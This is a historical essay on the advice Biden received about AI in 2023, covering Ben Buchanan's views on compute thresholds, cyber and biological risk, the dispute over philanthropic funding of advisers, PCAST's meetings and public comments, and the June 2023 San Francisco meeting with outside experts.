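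Under the resulting policy, Buchanan told The Cipher Brief, the agencies that already regulated health care, housing and finance would deal with AI in those fields, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it. No single regulator was responsible for the most powerful general-purpose systems, often called frontier systems, so the administration set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST to develop tests and used the Defense Production Act to make companies share their results. Officials had found this gap in the government's existing powers, and the argument about computing power helped them fill it.

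But a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. Adapting a freely available model to a specialized task, which Prabhakar warned people could do cheaply, takes very little computing power. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A threshold is therefore more likely to cover the first model with a dangerous ability than later models that match it with less computing power.

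### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and China

Few of Buchanan's public statements date from 2023. Italy Meets Hollywood's *White House AI Advisor Buchanan Says US Is “Catching Up”* summarizes a Business Insider article from that November, in which he said that industry had a head start on AI but the government was working quickly to catch up. He also said the government's talks with the big companies had mainly concerned the voluntary commitments, not the October order.

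Buchanan's own field was cyberattacks. He told ChinaTalk that an attacker usually has to find a flaw in a target's software and then exploit it. People who can find these flaws are among an intelligence agency's most valuable staff because the work is so difficult, and AI could automate part of it. He thought the same tools could eventually favor defenders, since a company could run them on its own code before releasing it, but he expected a long and risky transition. He recalled pushing in 2023 for the AI Cyber Challenge, a government competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. A similar contest in 2016 had produced machines far less capable than the best human hackers.

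Buchanan often stressed that the government knew things about biological weapons that the companies did not. He told CSIS that employees of AI companies had told him they lacked expertise in biology and would welcome help from federal scientists. By 2026 he was speaking more urgently. In a conversation with Chris Krebs of CBS News, reported by AlterNet, he said AI was outperforming PhD-level virologists on questions in their own subject, and that the risk of it helping a weapons program was "not hypothetical". That evidence came after the October order, so in 2023 he would have had to ask Biden to act on a projection.

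Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that he saw China as a danger mainly because it could use AI to modernize its military and repress its own people. He also wanted the United States to use AI for its own defense and intelligence. In June 2025 he told Legal Tech News that there were national security applications he wanted the United States to have before China, "full stop". An adviser with that goal was unlikely to recommend the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for. But he did not think safety and speed were in conflict. At CSIS he compared AI to the early railroads, which had many accidents. Once companies and the government agreed on safety standards, accidents fell and the trains went faster.

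His account of the administration's priorities changed after he left office. In the June 2024 podcast, he said the companies had promised to test their systems for security threats and also for "societal risks, bias, and discrimination". He cited medical algorithms that had recommended worse treatment for people of color, and called such harm real and unacceptable. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that even the voluntary commitments had focused on national security and safety, and that he would hesitate to go much beyond those risks. The 2024 account is the better guide to what the White House was asking of companies in 2023 because it is closer to the events. The later one may reflect the question he was asked, which was about when the government should step in, or a political climate in which national security arguments carried more weight.

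### AI that acts against people

Buchanan spent much less time on the possibility that an AI system might turn against people on its own. In December 2023, the cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch interviewed him for Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI*. The published summary lists, among the topics, why people need not fear being killed by "Terminator AIs" but do have reason to fear "evil people using AI". Alperovitch probably wrote that wording, but it is the closest thing to a statement from Buchanan on the subject that year, and it fits what Buchanan said later.

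When the Washington AI Network's host asked Buchanan in June 2024 about "doomsdayers" such as Elon Musk, he said that Musk had come to the White House for a good conversation about risks and benefits. He added that Musk ran an AI company himself and that all these companies needed to build the technology safely. A few months later, Scripps News' *Biden's AI advisor speaks on AI policy, deepfakes* quoted his answer to a question about whether he worried more about killer robots or about algorithms that affect people's housing. He said that AI policy was "like a decathlon" and that the country could not skip any of the events, but he did not say which one he thought was most important.

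In the late-2025 interview, Buchanan discussed AI systems that help to build better AI systems, which many researchers consider a route to losing control of AI, but he mentioned them only as a sign that progress was continuing. When asked what the government should guard against, he gave bioterrorism and cyberattacks as examples of "tail risks", meaning unlikely events with very bad results. He may have taken loss of control more seriously in private, but in public he argued for preparing for catastrophic risk almost entirely on the ground that people would misuse AI.

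### What reached Biden

Buchanan believed that he rose in the White House because he could explain AI to people who had to "manage the entire world", and he listed Biden, Sullivan and Reed among them. This is good evidence that he briefed the president at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or which dangers he covered. He also spoke to a PCAST working group as an adviser.

Buchanan was in the Oval Office when Biden met four leading senators to discuss legislation, the day after the president signed the October order. It is one of the few occasions in 2023 when the two were definitely in the same room. In June 2024 Buchanan said that AI was often part of the president's daily intelligence brief, but he did not say when that had started.

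Biden certainly absorbed the argument about chips. Buchanan said the president had recently brought up the controls, unprompted, with steelworkers in Pennsylvania, and had told them how he defended the policy when Xi Jinping complained. On other matters, Biden seems to have kept his own interests. Buchanan told Scripps News that the president wanted to know what AI meant for workers, consumers and ordinary families. The part of Biden's speech at the signing that Buchanan remembered was the deepfake story, which Biden had also told in the Oval Office. According to Buchanan, Biden said he couldn't tell the fake from the real thing, and the experience had been "catalyzing".

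### The dispute over funders

Some critics think donors worried about catastrophic risk bought influence over the administration by paying for its experts. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on the Horizon fellowship, which placed AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon's summary, *Billionaire-backed Horizon AI fellowship network embeds advisers across US government*, describes the fellows as pressing policymakers to put apocalyptic scenarios first, possibly drawing attention away from bias, privacy and jobs. Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

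Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in July 2024 in letters to four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited a press report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows working on AI at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". Cruz named Tantum Collins, a National Security Council staffer who had spent five years at Google DeepMind, but did not mention Buchanan.

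In the same letter, Cruz also objected to reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded staff at OSTP, and he called the office's concern with algorithmic discrimination "alarmist". He thought that outside money had helped to put civil-rights harms on the agenda, whereas Bordelon's critics feared that it would push them off. That September, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), Cruz also asked Matheny, who by then ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to explain RAND's part in drafting the October order.

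Documents made public in April 2026 in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. CSET had received $97 million, almost all of its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls.

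Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied" with the legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Because of the reimbursements, taxpayers ultimately paid for Buchanan's work under this arrangement, so Cruz's description of a billionaire paying officials' salaries does not fit his case. The Examiner reported no instruction or request from a donor, and acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean that its funders dictated his opinions. It also did not report how long the arrangement lasted, so the documents reveal little about his time as special adviser. The timing also counts against a simple story of favors for Anthropic, because Buchanan made his case for computing power in 2020, before the company existed. Nvidia, a much bigger AI business, lost a large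 part of its Chinese market because of the chip controls.

A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Donors can change policy without giving orders, by paying for people who already share their concerns to become the obvious experts when a new administration starts hiring. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET since 2019, including when Buchanan published his argument, so this probably happened to some extent. But the adviser it brought to the White House talked about chips, hackers and China far more than about extinction.

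About a year after leaving the government, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he did some advising for Anthropic and other cybersecurity and AI companies. He disclosed this while discussing an Anthropic report on Chinese hacking. The Examiner's documents contain no evidence that he did such work while in office, but the connection is still a reason for some caution about his recollections, particularly when he defends the controls and safety tests he helped to create.

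## What did the science advisory council tell Biden?

PCAST met Biden to discuss AI twice in 2023, on 4 April at the White House and on 27 September in San Francisco. Both discussions were closed, but most of the council's other work on AI was public, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies like it to hold open meetings and release their papers. That public work is the best guide to what its members thought Biden should hear.

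### The meeting of 4 April

Biden opened the April meeting in the State Dining Room by joking that the reporters were so calm because they thought AI was watching them. He said the council's meetings were some of his favorites and that during the Obama years he used to keep the members late because he wanted to learn more.

He then told them that AI could help with disease and climate change but also posed potential risks to society, the economy and national security. He named bias and disinformation as particular harms. Turning to social media, he asked Congress for a privacy law that would limit the personal data companies collect, ban advertising aimed at children, and make companies put health and safety first. As he finished, a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be."

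Biden's aides presumably prepared his opening remarks, so the remarks are evidence of what the White House wanted to emphasize before the scientists spoke. His unscripted answer to the reporter is a better guide to his own opinion. He may have seen Prabhakar's ChatGPT demonstration by then, but he was still undecided.

The minutes PCAST published for its May meeting mention the 4 April discussion with Biden only in passing. Members talked about it in private while preparing for the public part of the May meeting. The minutes do not record what Biden asked or what anyone answered.

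The council's most visible step after the April meeting came on 13 May, less than six weeks later, when it announced a working group on generative AI. Biden may have asked for the group, or the members may already have been planning it.

### The working group on generative AI

Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, led the group. It included the council's four members from technology companies: Bill Dally of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Phil Venables of Google, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor. The other three members were the economist Jon Levin of Stanford, the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter of Berkeley, and the computational biologist Bill Press of the University of Texas at Austin.

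The four company members knew the technology well, and their employers all stood to gain from its rapid adoption. Nothing public suggests that they steered the group, but discussing a slowdown in training new models there would have been awkward. Nobody in the group specialized in civil rights or labor. Horvitz, who had worked on AI's social effects for years, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk at the end of May.

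The group began with disinformation, looking for ways to detect and counter AI-generated falsehoods and deepfakes without sacrificing free speech or people's contact with their elected representatives. It left open the possibility of asking about other aspects of generative AI later. Countering disinformation is hard because an official who orders a website to take down a false story has to decide what is false, and the First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech. Checking where a recording came from, as Prabhakar later proposed for the government's own videos, is easier to defend because nobody has to decide whether its contents are true.

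PCAST asked the public five questions, all about deception. It asked how people could find trustworthy information and confirm the source of a piece of media, and how to deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate citizens' beliefs. It asked which technologies, policies and infrastructure could help counter disinformation. It also asked how to keep AI-generated noise from drowning out the public's contact with politicians, and how to teach everyone, including the country's leaders, to recognize fakes.

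In the rest of the announcement, the council described tools that could design new drugs and materials, advise doctors, and speed up the writing of computer code. It also warned that generative AI could worsen bias and inequality, violate privacy, and undermine intellectual property, but it asked no questions about these harms. It did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Part of the explanation may be that other offices were gathering opinions on other subjects. The council pointed people to two requests from OSTP, one on national priorities for AI and one on how employers use automated tools to monitor and manage workers, and to a third from a Commerce Department agency on holding AI systems accountable. Someone worried about surveillance at work could respond to OSTP's request on that subject. None of the three requests was mainly about catastrophic risk.

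### The public session of 19 May

The council met in San Diego on 18 and 19 May, without Prabhakar, who was at a G7 meeting in Japan. On the second morning it held two panels on AI, one about science and one about society. Biden did not attend, but the talks are the best public evidence of what the members could draw on, besides their own expertise, when they next saw him.

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed AI research at Nvidia, spoke first. Her team had applied the method behind language models to genomes. They trained a model on all the known genomes of viruses and bacteria, then on COVID variants from the first year of the pandemic. The model predicted later variants, including delta and omicron. It also generated variants that had not yet appeared, which she said could help people develop vaccines and drugs.

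A program that proposes new forms of a dangerous virus might also interest an attacker, a fear close to the one Prabhakar and Buchanan expressed about AI and biology. The minutes don't record Anandkumar or anyone else raising this. Her other examples were harmless. One was a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing ones, so forecasters could run many more scenarios and better estimate the risk of bad weather. Another was a medical catheter whose shape stopped bacteria from swimming up it, cutting contamination about a hundredfold.

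Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described how his company had moved from games to science. The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for a computer to check. His team's program AlphaGo learned which positions and moves were promising and searched only among those. The company then turned to proteins, whose three-dimensional shapes can take years to determine in a laboratory. Its program AlphaFold could predict a shape in seconds. It had predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins, and anyone could look them up for free. Biologists were using these structures to develop a better malaria vaccine and enzymes that break down plastic.

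Hassabis ended by calling for scientists to use AI responsibly, and said that ethics and safety had been central to DeepMind since 2010. Eleven days later, he signed the extinction statement. The summary of his talk doesn't mention extinction, so one of the most prominent people concerned about that risk seems to have left it out of his prepared talk to the president's science advisers.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought AI had reached an inflection point and would soon move into the physical world through robots. She saw AI as a way to help people do their work. For example, cameras could help surgical teams keep track of tedious but critical tasks, and researchers at her institute had found that a language model made call-center workers 14 percent more productive on average, with the least skilled gaining most. She warned that AI was already amplifying human biases and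 that industry increasingly dominated research and hiring. She also called for public investment in a national research effort, and made the same appeal to Biden the following month.

The second panel began with Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago, who studies computation and behavior. He was impressed that one chat program could write code, help people cancel subscriptions, and explain in the style of the King James Bible how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. But ChatGPT also cited articles that did not exist and invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor.

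Mullainathan thought that the same use of AI could be good or bad depending on the user. Having ChatGPT write a cover letter might seem like cheating, but it could put a job applicant on a more equal footing if she comes from a disadvantaged background and has never been told what a good letter contains. He wanted researchers to work out how to evaluate generative models, since the usual tests for older AI systems do not apply to them, and to study what happens when people and AI work together.

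Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was the most pessimistic of the six. He said that US wages had grown quickly for every demographic group in the decades after the Second World War, but that from around 1980 inequality rose sharply and the real earnings of less educated groups fell. His research suggested that automation was central to this change, because digital technology had taken over tasks in offices and factories without creating enough new ones for the workers it displaced. Early evidence suggested that AI could have the same effect.

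He did not think this was inevitable, since companies could choose to build AI that makes workers more capable. But he considered current language models badly suited to that purpose because people cannot see how they arrive at their answers, and they sound more authoritative than they should. He also described a feedback loop in which models fill the internet with their mistakes and biases, and developers train new models on that material. He wanted models that gave their sources, let people question their reasoning, and perhaps checked one another. He believed the industry would need "a significant regulatory shock" to move in that direction.

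The last speaker was Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, whose subject was closest to the working group's questions. She said that clumsy English had made Russian agents less effective at spreading false stories during the 2016 election. Language models can remove that weakness. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing, and they mistook specific details and quotations for signs of a human author. She feared that people might eventually stop believing anything they read.

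Kreps also worried that someone could use AI to fake public support for a law. She and her collaborators had tested this by giving an earlier version of the model behind ChatGPT advocacy letters written by students, then having it generate new ones about guns, health and schools. They sent the new letters to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. She told the council that the response rate was low, and several people commented that it would be interesting to live in a world where AI wrote to AI.

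Politicians leave a lot of genuine mail unanswered, so a low response rate to AI letters proves little unless it is compared with the rate for human ones. In the published study, Kreps and her co-author Douglas Kriner reported that legislators were only slightly less likely to answer the letters written by AI. That is good evidence that most offices could not tell the difference, but it doesn't show that such letters would change anyone's vote.

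Kreps suggested that people call their representatives instead of emailing, though she admitted that voices could be cloned. She had worked with OpenAI on national security. ChatGPT had refused to write an opinion piece supporting Russia's position on Ukraine, and she thought the company was doing as well as it could but that its safeguards were still inadequate.

### Which harms the council heard about

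| Harm | Raised on 19 May by |
|---|---|
| Disinformation, fake public opinion and loss of trust | Kreps, Acemoglu |
| Mistakes and invented facts | Mullainathan, Acemoglu |
| Bias | Li, Acemoglu |
| Lost jobs and lower pay | Acemoglu |
| Surveillance and mass data collection | Acemoglu |
| Too much power in a few companies | Li, Acemoglu |
| AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks | Nobody |
| Loss of control or extinction | Nobody |

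Kreps devoted her whole talk to disinformation, and Acemoglu spent most of his on work and the design of language models. Two speakers mentioned bias, but only in a few sentences, and neither is on record describing a particular person who had lost a job or a loan or been wrongly arrested. The council heard little about civil-rights harms and, as far as the minutes show, nothing about catastrophic risk, probably because it had invited three AI researchers to talk about scientific progress and three social scientists to talk about society, but no biosecurity expert or civil-rights advocate.

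The official who wrote the minutes condensed each talk to about a page and left out both question periods, noting only who had moderated them. The minutes are missing at least one relevant comment. In his talk, Acemoglu mentioned Hassabis's comment about reliability scores, which would show users how far to trust an answer. The summary of Hassabis's talk doesn't include it, so he probably made it while taking questions. A council member could also have asked him about extinction. The council livestreamed the session, and a recording would show what he was asked and how he answered.

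### What the public wrote to the council

Before the working group asked for comments, the council had received almost none about AI. Those that PCAST (2023) published for 22 March to 10 May consist of a single essay on AI and the evolution of consciousness. Its author mentioned the fear that people could lose control of an AI system that commanded nuclear weapons, but attributed such fears to uncertainty about death and assured the council that there would be no nuclear war.

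The invitation of 13 May brought more practical suggestions. A later compilation by PCAST (2023) contains eleven submissions from individuals on generative AI, written between 25 July and 14 August. Most dealt with disinformation, and none mentioned extinction. Other submissions included a survey of about 70 people on ChatGPT in schools and a message about regulating devices that connect to the brain.

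Some of the advice would have been useful to a group trying to protect free speech. Mack Blackburn and two colleagues at Leidos, a defense contractor, warned against relying on software that detects AI-written text. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.99, and they did worst on text from newer, larger models. In one test, such software had wrongly flagged up to 20 percent of students as using AI. Blackburn's team preferred keeping a record of where information came from. David Broniatowski of George Washington University suggested that search engines promote official sources, but urged caution because elected representatives sometimes spread misinformation themselves.

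Francesca Tripodi and Justin Reich, who study how people search for information, favored teaching. They had shown 822 people a 90-second video on spotting misinformation and found that the viewers' search skills improved significantly. This is encouraging, but they tested people right after the video, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

The submission that came closest to addressing catastrophic risk was from Eoghan Stafford, a political scientist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Britain. He wrote that the most advanced models had abilities their designers had not anticipated, some of which were not apparent at first. He wanted the government to fund research into which dangerous abilities to test for, set common standards for the tests, and eventually require companies to have outside auditors examine their most powerful models before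 release. He drew on a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues about testing AI for extreme risks.

Stafford asked for much the same kind of testing as people who worried about biological weapons or loss of control, but his concern was that autocrats would use AI to write propaganda, impersonate ordinary citizens and build spyware. That may be because the question he was answering was about manipulation. Vince Minerva, a member of the public, came close to discussing loss of control when he quoted a Microsoft paper on the need to keep AI under human control. The quotation was one item in a list of 17 kinds of requirement for trustworthy AI.

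Organizations also wrote to the group. Public Citizen's *Comments to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) began with the threat that generative AI posed to democracy and social trust. *PCAST Comment* (2023), from Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns to reform the information ecosystem, praised Biden for the voluntary commitments. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for computing researchers, emphasized what academic research could contribute. Among civil-rights groups, ADL and The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, sent comments.

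The lack of warnings about catastrophe in these comments is weak evidence of how many Americans were worried about it, because the council asked five questions and none was about that risk.

The comments may also have made little difference. The day after the announcement, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, told the council in a statement that a call for public comment "should not be treated lightly" and reminded it of its legal duty to work in the open. In the announcement, the council had said it might invite some contributors to present their ideas but could not promise to correspond with everyone.

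Susan Aaronson of George Washington University and two co-authors submitted discouraging evidence to the council. Aaronson and a colleague had studied 68 countries and the European Union and found 43 national AI strategies. Only four governments offered evidence that public comments had helped shape the final text, and the United States was not among them. The working group never published recommendations on its five questions, and no public record connects Stafford's proposal to anything the council later told Biden.

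### The meeting of 27 September

Biden met the council again at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. His public remarks lasted nine minutes, according to the White House transcript, and covered AI, COVID vaccines, rural hospitals, patient safety and a possible government shutdown. He began by complaining that federal spending on research and development had fallen from 2 percent of the economy to 0.7 percent.

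Biden sounded more worried about AI than he had in April. He spoke of the "profound risk" it presented if people did not handle it well, and added that "we can't kid ourselves". He told the council that he had already met 10 or 12 of the leading people in AI and found "vast differences" among them about both its potential and its dangers.

Biden's examples were fairly concrete. He mentioned the 15 companies that had by then made voluntary commitments, which covered independent safety testing and watermarks for AI-generated images. He also welcomed the tentative deal to end the Hollywood writers' strike, which included assurances about how studios would use AI. He did not say what the profound risk was, so his listeners could have taken it to mean a biological attack, mass unemployment or a collapse of public trust.

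Biden also announced that he would take executive action on AI that fall, and he signed the October order 33 days later. Officials must already have been well into drafting it, so the council had little room to change its main provisions.

The discussion after the press left was probably more about science than danger. KTVU's *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit* lists the council's recommendations on extreme weather, the public health workforce, patient safety, and research and development. AI is not on the list, perhaps because the working group had not finished its work. But before the reporters left, Biden said that "as we just heard" AI could transform research, so somebody had already made that case to him.

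The Associated Press reported that scientists talked to Biden about the origins of the universe and extreme weather. There is no public list of who spoke, but judging by their fields, the speakers were probably Perlmutter, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and Inez Fung, a Berkeley professor of atmospheric science whom KTVU named as one of three Bay Area professors on the council. Both subjects suit AI well because researchers in each field run slow, expensive simulations. Anandkumar had told the council in May how much faster AI could make them.

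### The April 2024 report

In May, the council's working group set out to assess the main opportunities and risks of generative AI and make recommendations to the president. The October order called for something narrower, a report from the council within 180 days on how AI could help research on major social and global problems. The report was also to cover what might hinder researchers from using AI well and how they could use it responsibly.

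Disinformation was no longer the group's first concern. In the order, Biden gave the work on labeling AI-generated content to the Commerce Department and told several agencies to deal with the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks. The change made practical sense, because these agencies had staff and legal powers that an advisory panel lacked, and Greene, Tao and their colleagues had most to offer on research. But the president's outside scientists were now advising him mainly on how to use AI for discovery.

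Tao presented the results to the council on 23 April 2024, four days before the deadline. According to the council's minutes (PCAST, 2024), his examples included predicting natural disasters, managing water and monitoring greenhouse gases. He hoped scientists could build on AlphaFold to model an entire human cell, so that they could try out treatments on a computer before testing them in animals or people. AI had also sped up simulations of the universe, and he thought it might one day help produce new fundamental theories of physics.

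The finished report, *Supercharging Research*, urged the government to give many more researchers access to computing power, data and AI models, as Li had wanted. It also asked scientists to plan for responsible use from the start of a project and to keep human experts in charge of checking AI's output. Biden received this advice about six months after he signed the October order, so it could influence only how agencies carried out the order.

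## What was said at the San Francisco meeting of 20 June 2023?

On the afternoon of 20 June 2023, Biden met eight outside experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Arati Prabhakar joined them. Reporters had to leave after four minutes, but six of the guests later described the discussion, so there is more evidence about it than about either of Biden's meetings with the science council.

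### The eight guests

- Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, he was well known for criticizing social media companies.
- Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, had campaigned for years on children's use of media and technology.
- Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which researches and publicizes the harm AI does. TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* traces her interest to her time at MIT, when she noticed that AI projects she had built worked less well on her face than on those of lighter-skinned classmates.
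- Rob Reich, a political scientist and philosopher at Stanford, studied the ethics of technology.
- Fei-Fei Li, who had spoken to the science council in May, co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where Reich was an associate director. She had earlier led AI work at Google Cloud.
- Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, had been the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle.
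- Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley, shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a method of editing DNA known as CRISPR-Cas9, as the Innovative Genomics Institute's *Jennifer Doudna Short Bio* (2024) recounts.
- Sal Khan founded Khan Academy, a nonprofit that teaches school subjects free online. In March 2023 it had released Khanmigo, a tutor that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. He told a conference covered by Fortune (2023) that he had seen at once that students could use the model to cheat, and had added safeguards.

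A White House official explained the choice of guests in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The official said some had been outspoken about AI's effects on jobs, children and prejudice, or about the risks of leaving it unregulated. Others understood what it could do for education and medicine "if this technology is built safely from the start".

Most of this description fits. Steyer worked on children's issues, Buolamwini on prejudice, Khan on education and Doudna on medicine. The official mentioned jobs first, but none of the eight was best known for studying work, although Li had served on California's Future of Work Commission. The White House also had not invited a specialist in cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Harris came closest because he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause.

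Diamond wrote that Biden wanted a "non-industry perspective", and a Washington Post headline in the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI* (2023) called the guests critics of tech companies. No head of an AI company attended, though a note to the transcript of Biden's remarks names four of them, only because he mentioned their May visit to the White House. Several guests did have ties to the industry. Li advised Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies, Etzioni worked with the venture capital firm Madrona, and Khan's new AI tutor depended on OpenAI. The guests were more independent than the company heads, but few of them would have wanted Biden to slow down all AI development.

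### What Biden said first

Biden opened with uses of AI that people hardly notice, such as internet search and driving directions that avoid traffic. He expected AI to change teaching and to help with disease and climate change. Then he turned to the risks to "our society, to our economy, and our national security".

When describing his administration's response to these risks, he mentioned privacy, bias, disinformation, and making sure that AI systems were safe before release. He cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and his February order on bias in government systems, and announced that Vice President Kamala Harris would meet civil-rights and consumer groups in July. He said nothing more about national security. The prepared speech the guests had just heard was mostly about rights and consumer protection, and in it he again used the history of social media as a warning.

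"I have a lot to learn," Biden said, and asked the press to leave. Reporters shouted questions, all of them about his son Hunter, whose plea deal with prosecutors had become public that day.

Etzioni gave the fullest description of what came next in a conference interview later that summer, published as the Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023). He said the session lasted about 90 minutes and that he had three minutes to present his ideas to the president. His estimate matches Gangitano's record of when the press left and when the motorcade set off. If all eight guests had three minutes, their pitches would have taken less than half an hour, leaving about an hour for questions and general discussion.

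### Facial recognition, hiring and health care

Buolamwini described the meeting two days later in an interview on the news program Democracy Now!, published as *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*. She said she was hopeful because the conversation had started with what AI was doing to real people as well as what it could do.

Her main example was Robert Williams. In 2020, Detroit police arrested him at home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. He spent about 30 hours in custody. His is the first known case of its kind in the United States. Williams is Black, and Buolamwini's research helps explain why such errors are more common for some groups than others. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35 percent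 of darker-skinned women but for less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. A program learns what faces look like from examples, so it tends to do worst on groups with few examples. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph, but the same shortage of examples can affect both.

She also told the program's hosts that hiring software had repeated sexist patterns from past decisions while appearing neutral, and that inaccurate algorithms had led to people being refused life-saving health care.

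It is hard to tell how much of this she said to Biden and how much she added for the audience, because the host had just played a recording of Williams and asked about his case together with the meeting. Facial recognition is well established as a topic of the meeting, since TIME, Tristan Harris and Etzioni all mention it. TIME reports that she raised its use in policing, education and health care. Her interview is the only source for the point about hiring. It is plausible that she raised it, because she had posted on Twitter before the meeting that she wanted to discuss mortgages, housing, medical treatment and surveillance at work.

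Biden's only reported joke about AI that afternoon was about facial recognition. Etzioni recalled somebody telling Biden that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing congresswoman, and a very conservative senator both wanted to ban it. "Help me, Father," Biden replied. "Can there really be such a thing?" Etzioni couldn't remember the senator's name, but he may have been thinking of Jim Jordan, who is a member of the House. Jordan and Ocasio-Cortez had both criticized the technology at a 2019 hearing where Buolamwini testified, so she probably told Biden about them.

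She said on the program that even a system that never made a mistake could be used to track people wherever they went. She wanted the government to stop a trial of facial recognition at 25 airports, to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, and then to make it law. She didn't say whether she had asked Biden for these things.

### The objection to AI in schools

Some people at the meeting were excited about using AI in education, but Buolamwini was uneasy because she objected to the models they had in mind. She said the companies behind them would not disclose their training data and had relied on workers paid one or two dollars an hour to label disturbing material. She thought developers needed to start again from the foundations.

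She didn't name anyone, but she most likely meant Khan. Li had also praised AI's potential in education, and Biden had brought up teaching in his opening remarks. OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, and TIME had reported in January that workers in Kenya were labeling abusive text for the company for less than $2 an hour.

This is the clearest disagreement in any of the accounts. The safeguards Khan described to Fortune were meant to stop cheating, so they do not address her complaint about where the model came from. Her complaint also does not show that the tutor fails to help children learn. The accounts do not record any reply from Khan. NBC Bay Area's *A closer look* (2023) introduces an interview he gave about the meeting that evening, but its written summary does not include anything he said.

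### A "moonshot"

Li and Reich wanted money for public research. In a joint statement published by Stanford HAI (2023) ten days after the meeting, they said they had told Biden that this was America's "moonshot moment" for AI and that the government should invest in the technology as it had in NASA.

Li and Reich's argument started from the cost of building advanced AI. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, which big companies have and universities mostly lack. In 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models, universities three, and governments none. About 65 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and fewer than 1 percent into government. They thought better access to computing power would let academics do important research again and make public-sector jobs more attractive.

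They asked for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power for researchers. In a separate post, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting*, Li also asked for national laboratories modeled on CERN, the European physics center where many countries share equipment too expensive for any one of them.

The comparison with NASA overstated the scale of the research resource. A federal task force that included Li had estimated in January 2023 that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, about a hundredth of what the Apollo program cost in today's money. The estimate was still much more than the $140 million the White House had announced in May for seven new AI research institutes.

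Universities such as Stanford would have been among the main beneficiaries, so Li and Reich were partly arguing for their own side. Independent scientists with enough computing power could check companies' claims about bias or dangerous abilities, but they could also make AI more capable. A general investment in research does not determine which they do, a weakness in the case that Li and Reich did not address. They called deepfakes a real near-term threat and careful regulation crucial, but then warned that stifling innovation could let another country take the lead and lead to deaths that AI might have prevented.

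The word "moonshot" was likely to appeal to Biden, who had led a "cancer moonshot" as vice president after his son Beau died of brain cancer, and had relaunched it as president. Etzioni told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Biden was passionate about a bold effort against diseases like cancer and thought AI could transform biology.

Several guests used the word "moonshot," but they meant different things by it. For Li and Reich it meant public investment in research. Steyer used it in the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* while arguing that a handful of large companies must not decide AI's future, and in a San Francisco Chronicle headline it meant regulation. In 2024 Etzioni recalled, in Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?*, that the guests had gone around the group describing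 moonshot projects, by which he meant their dreams of how AI could help humanity. Biden could have come away thinking that the guests agreed when they wanted quite different policies.

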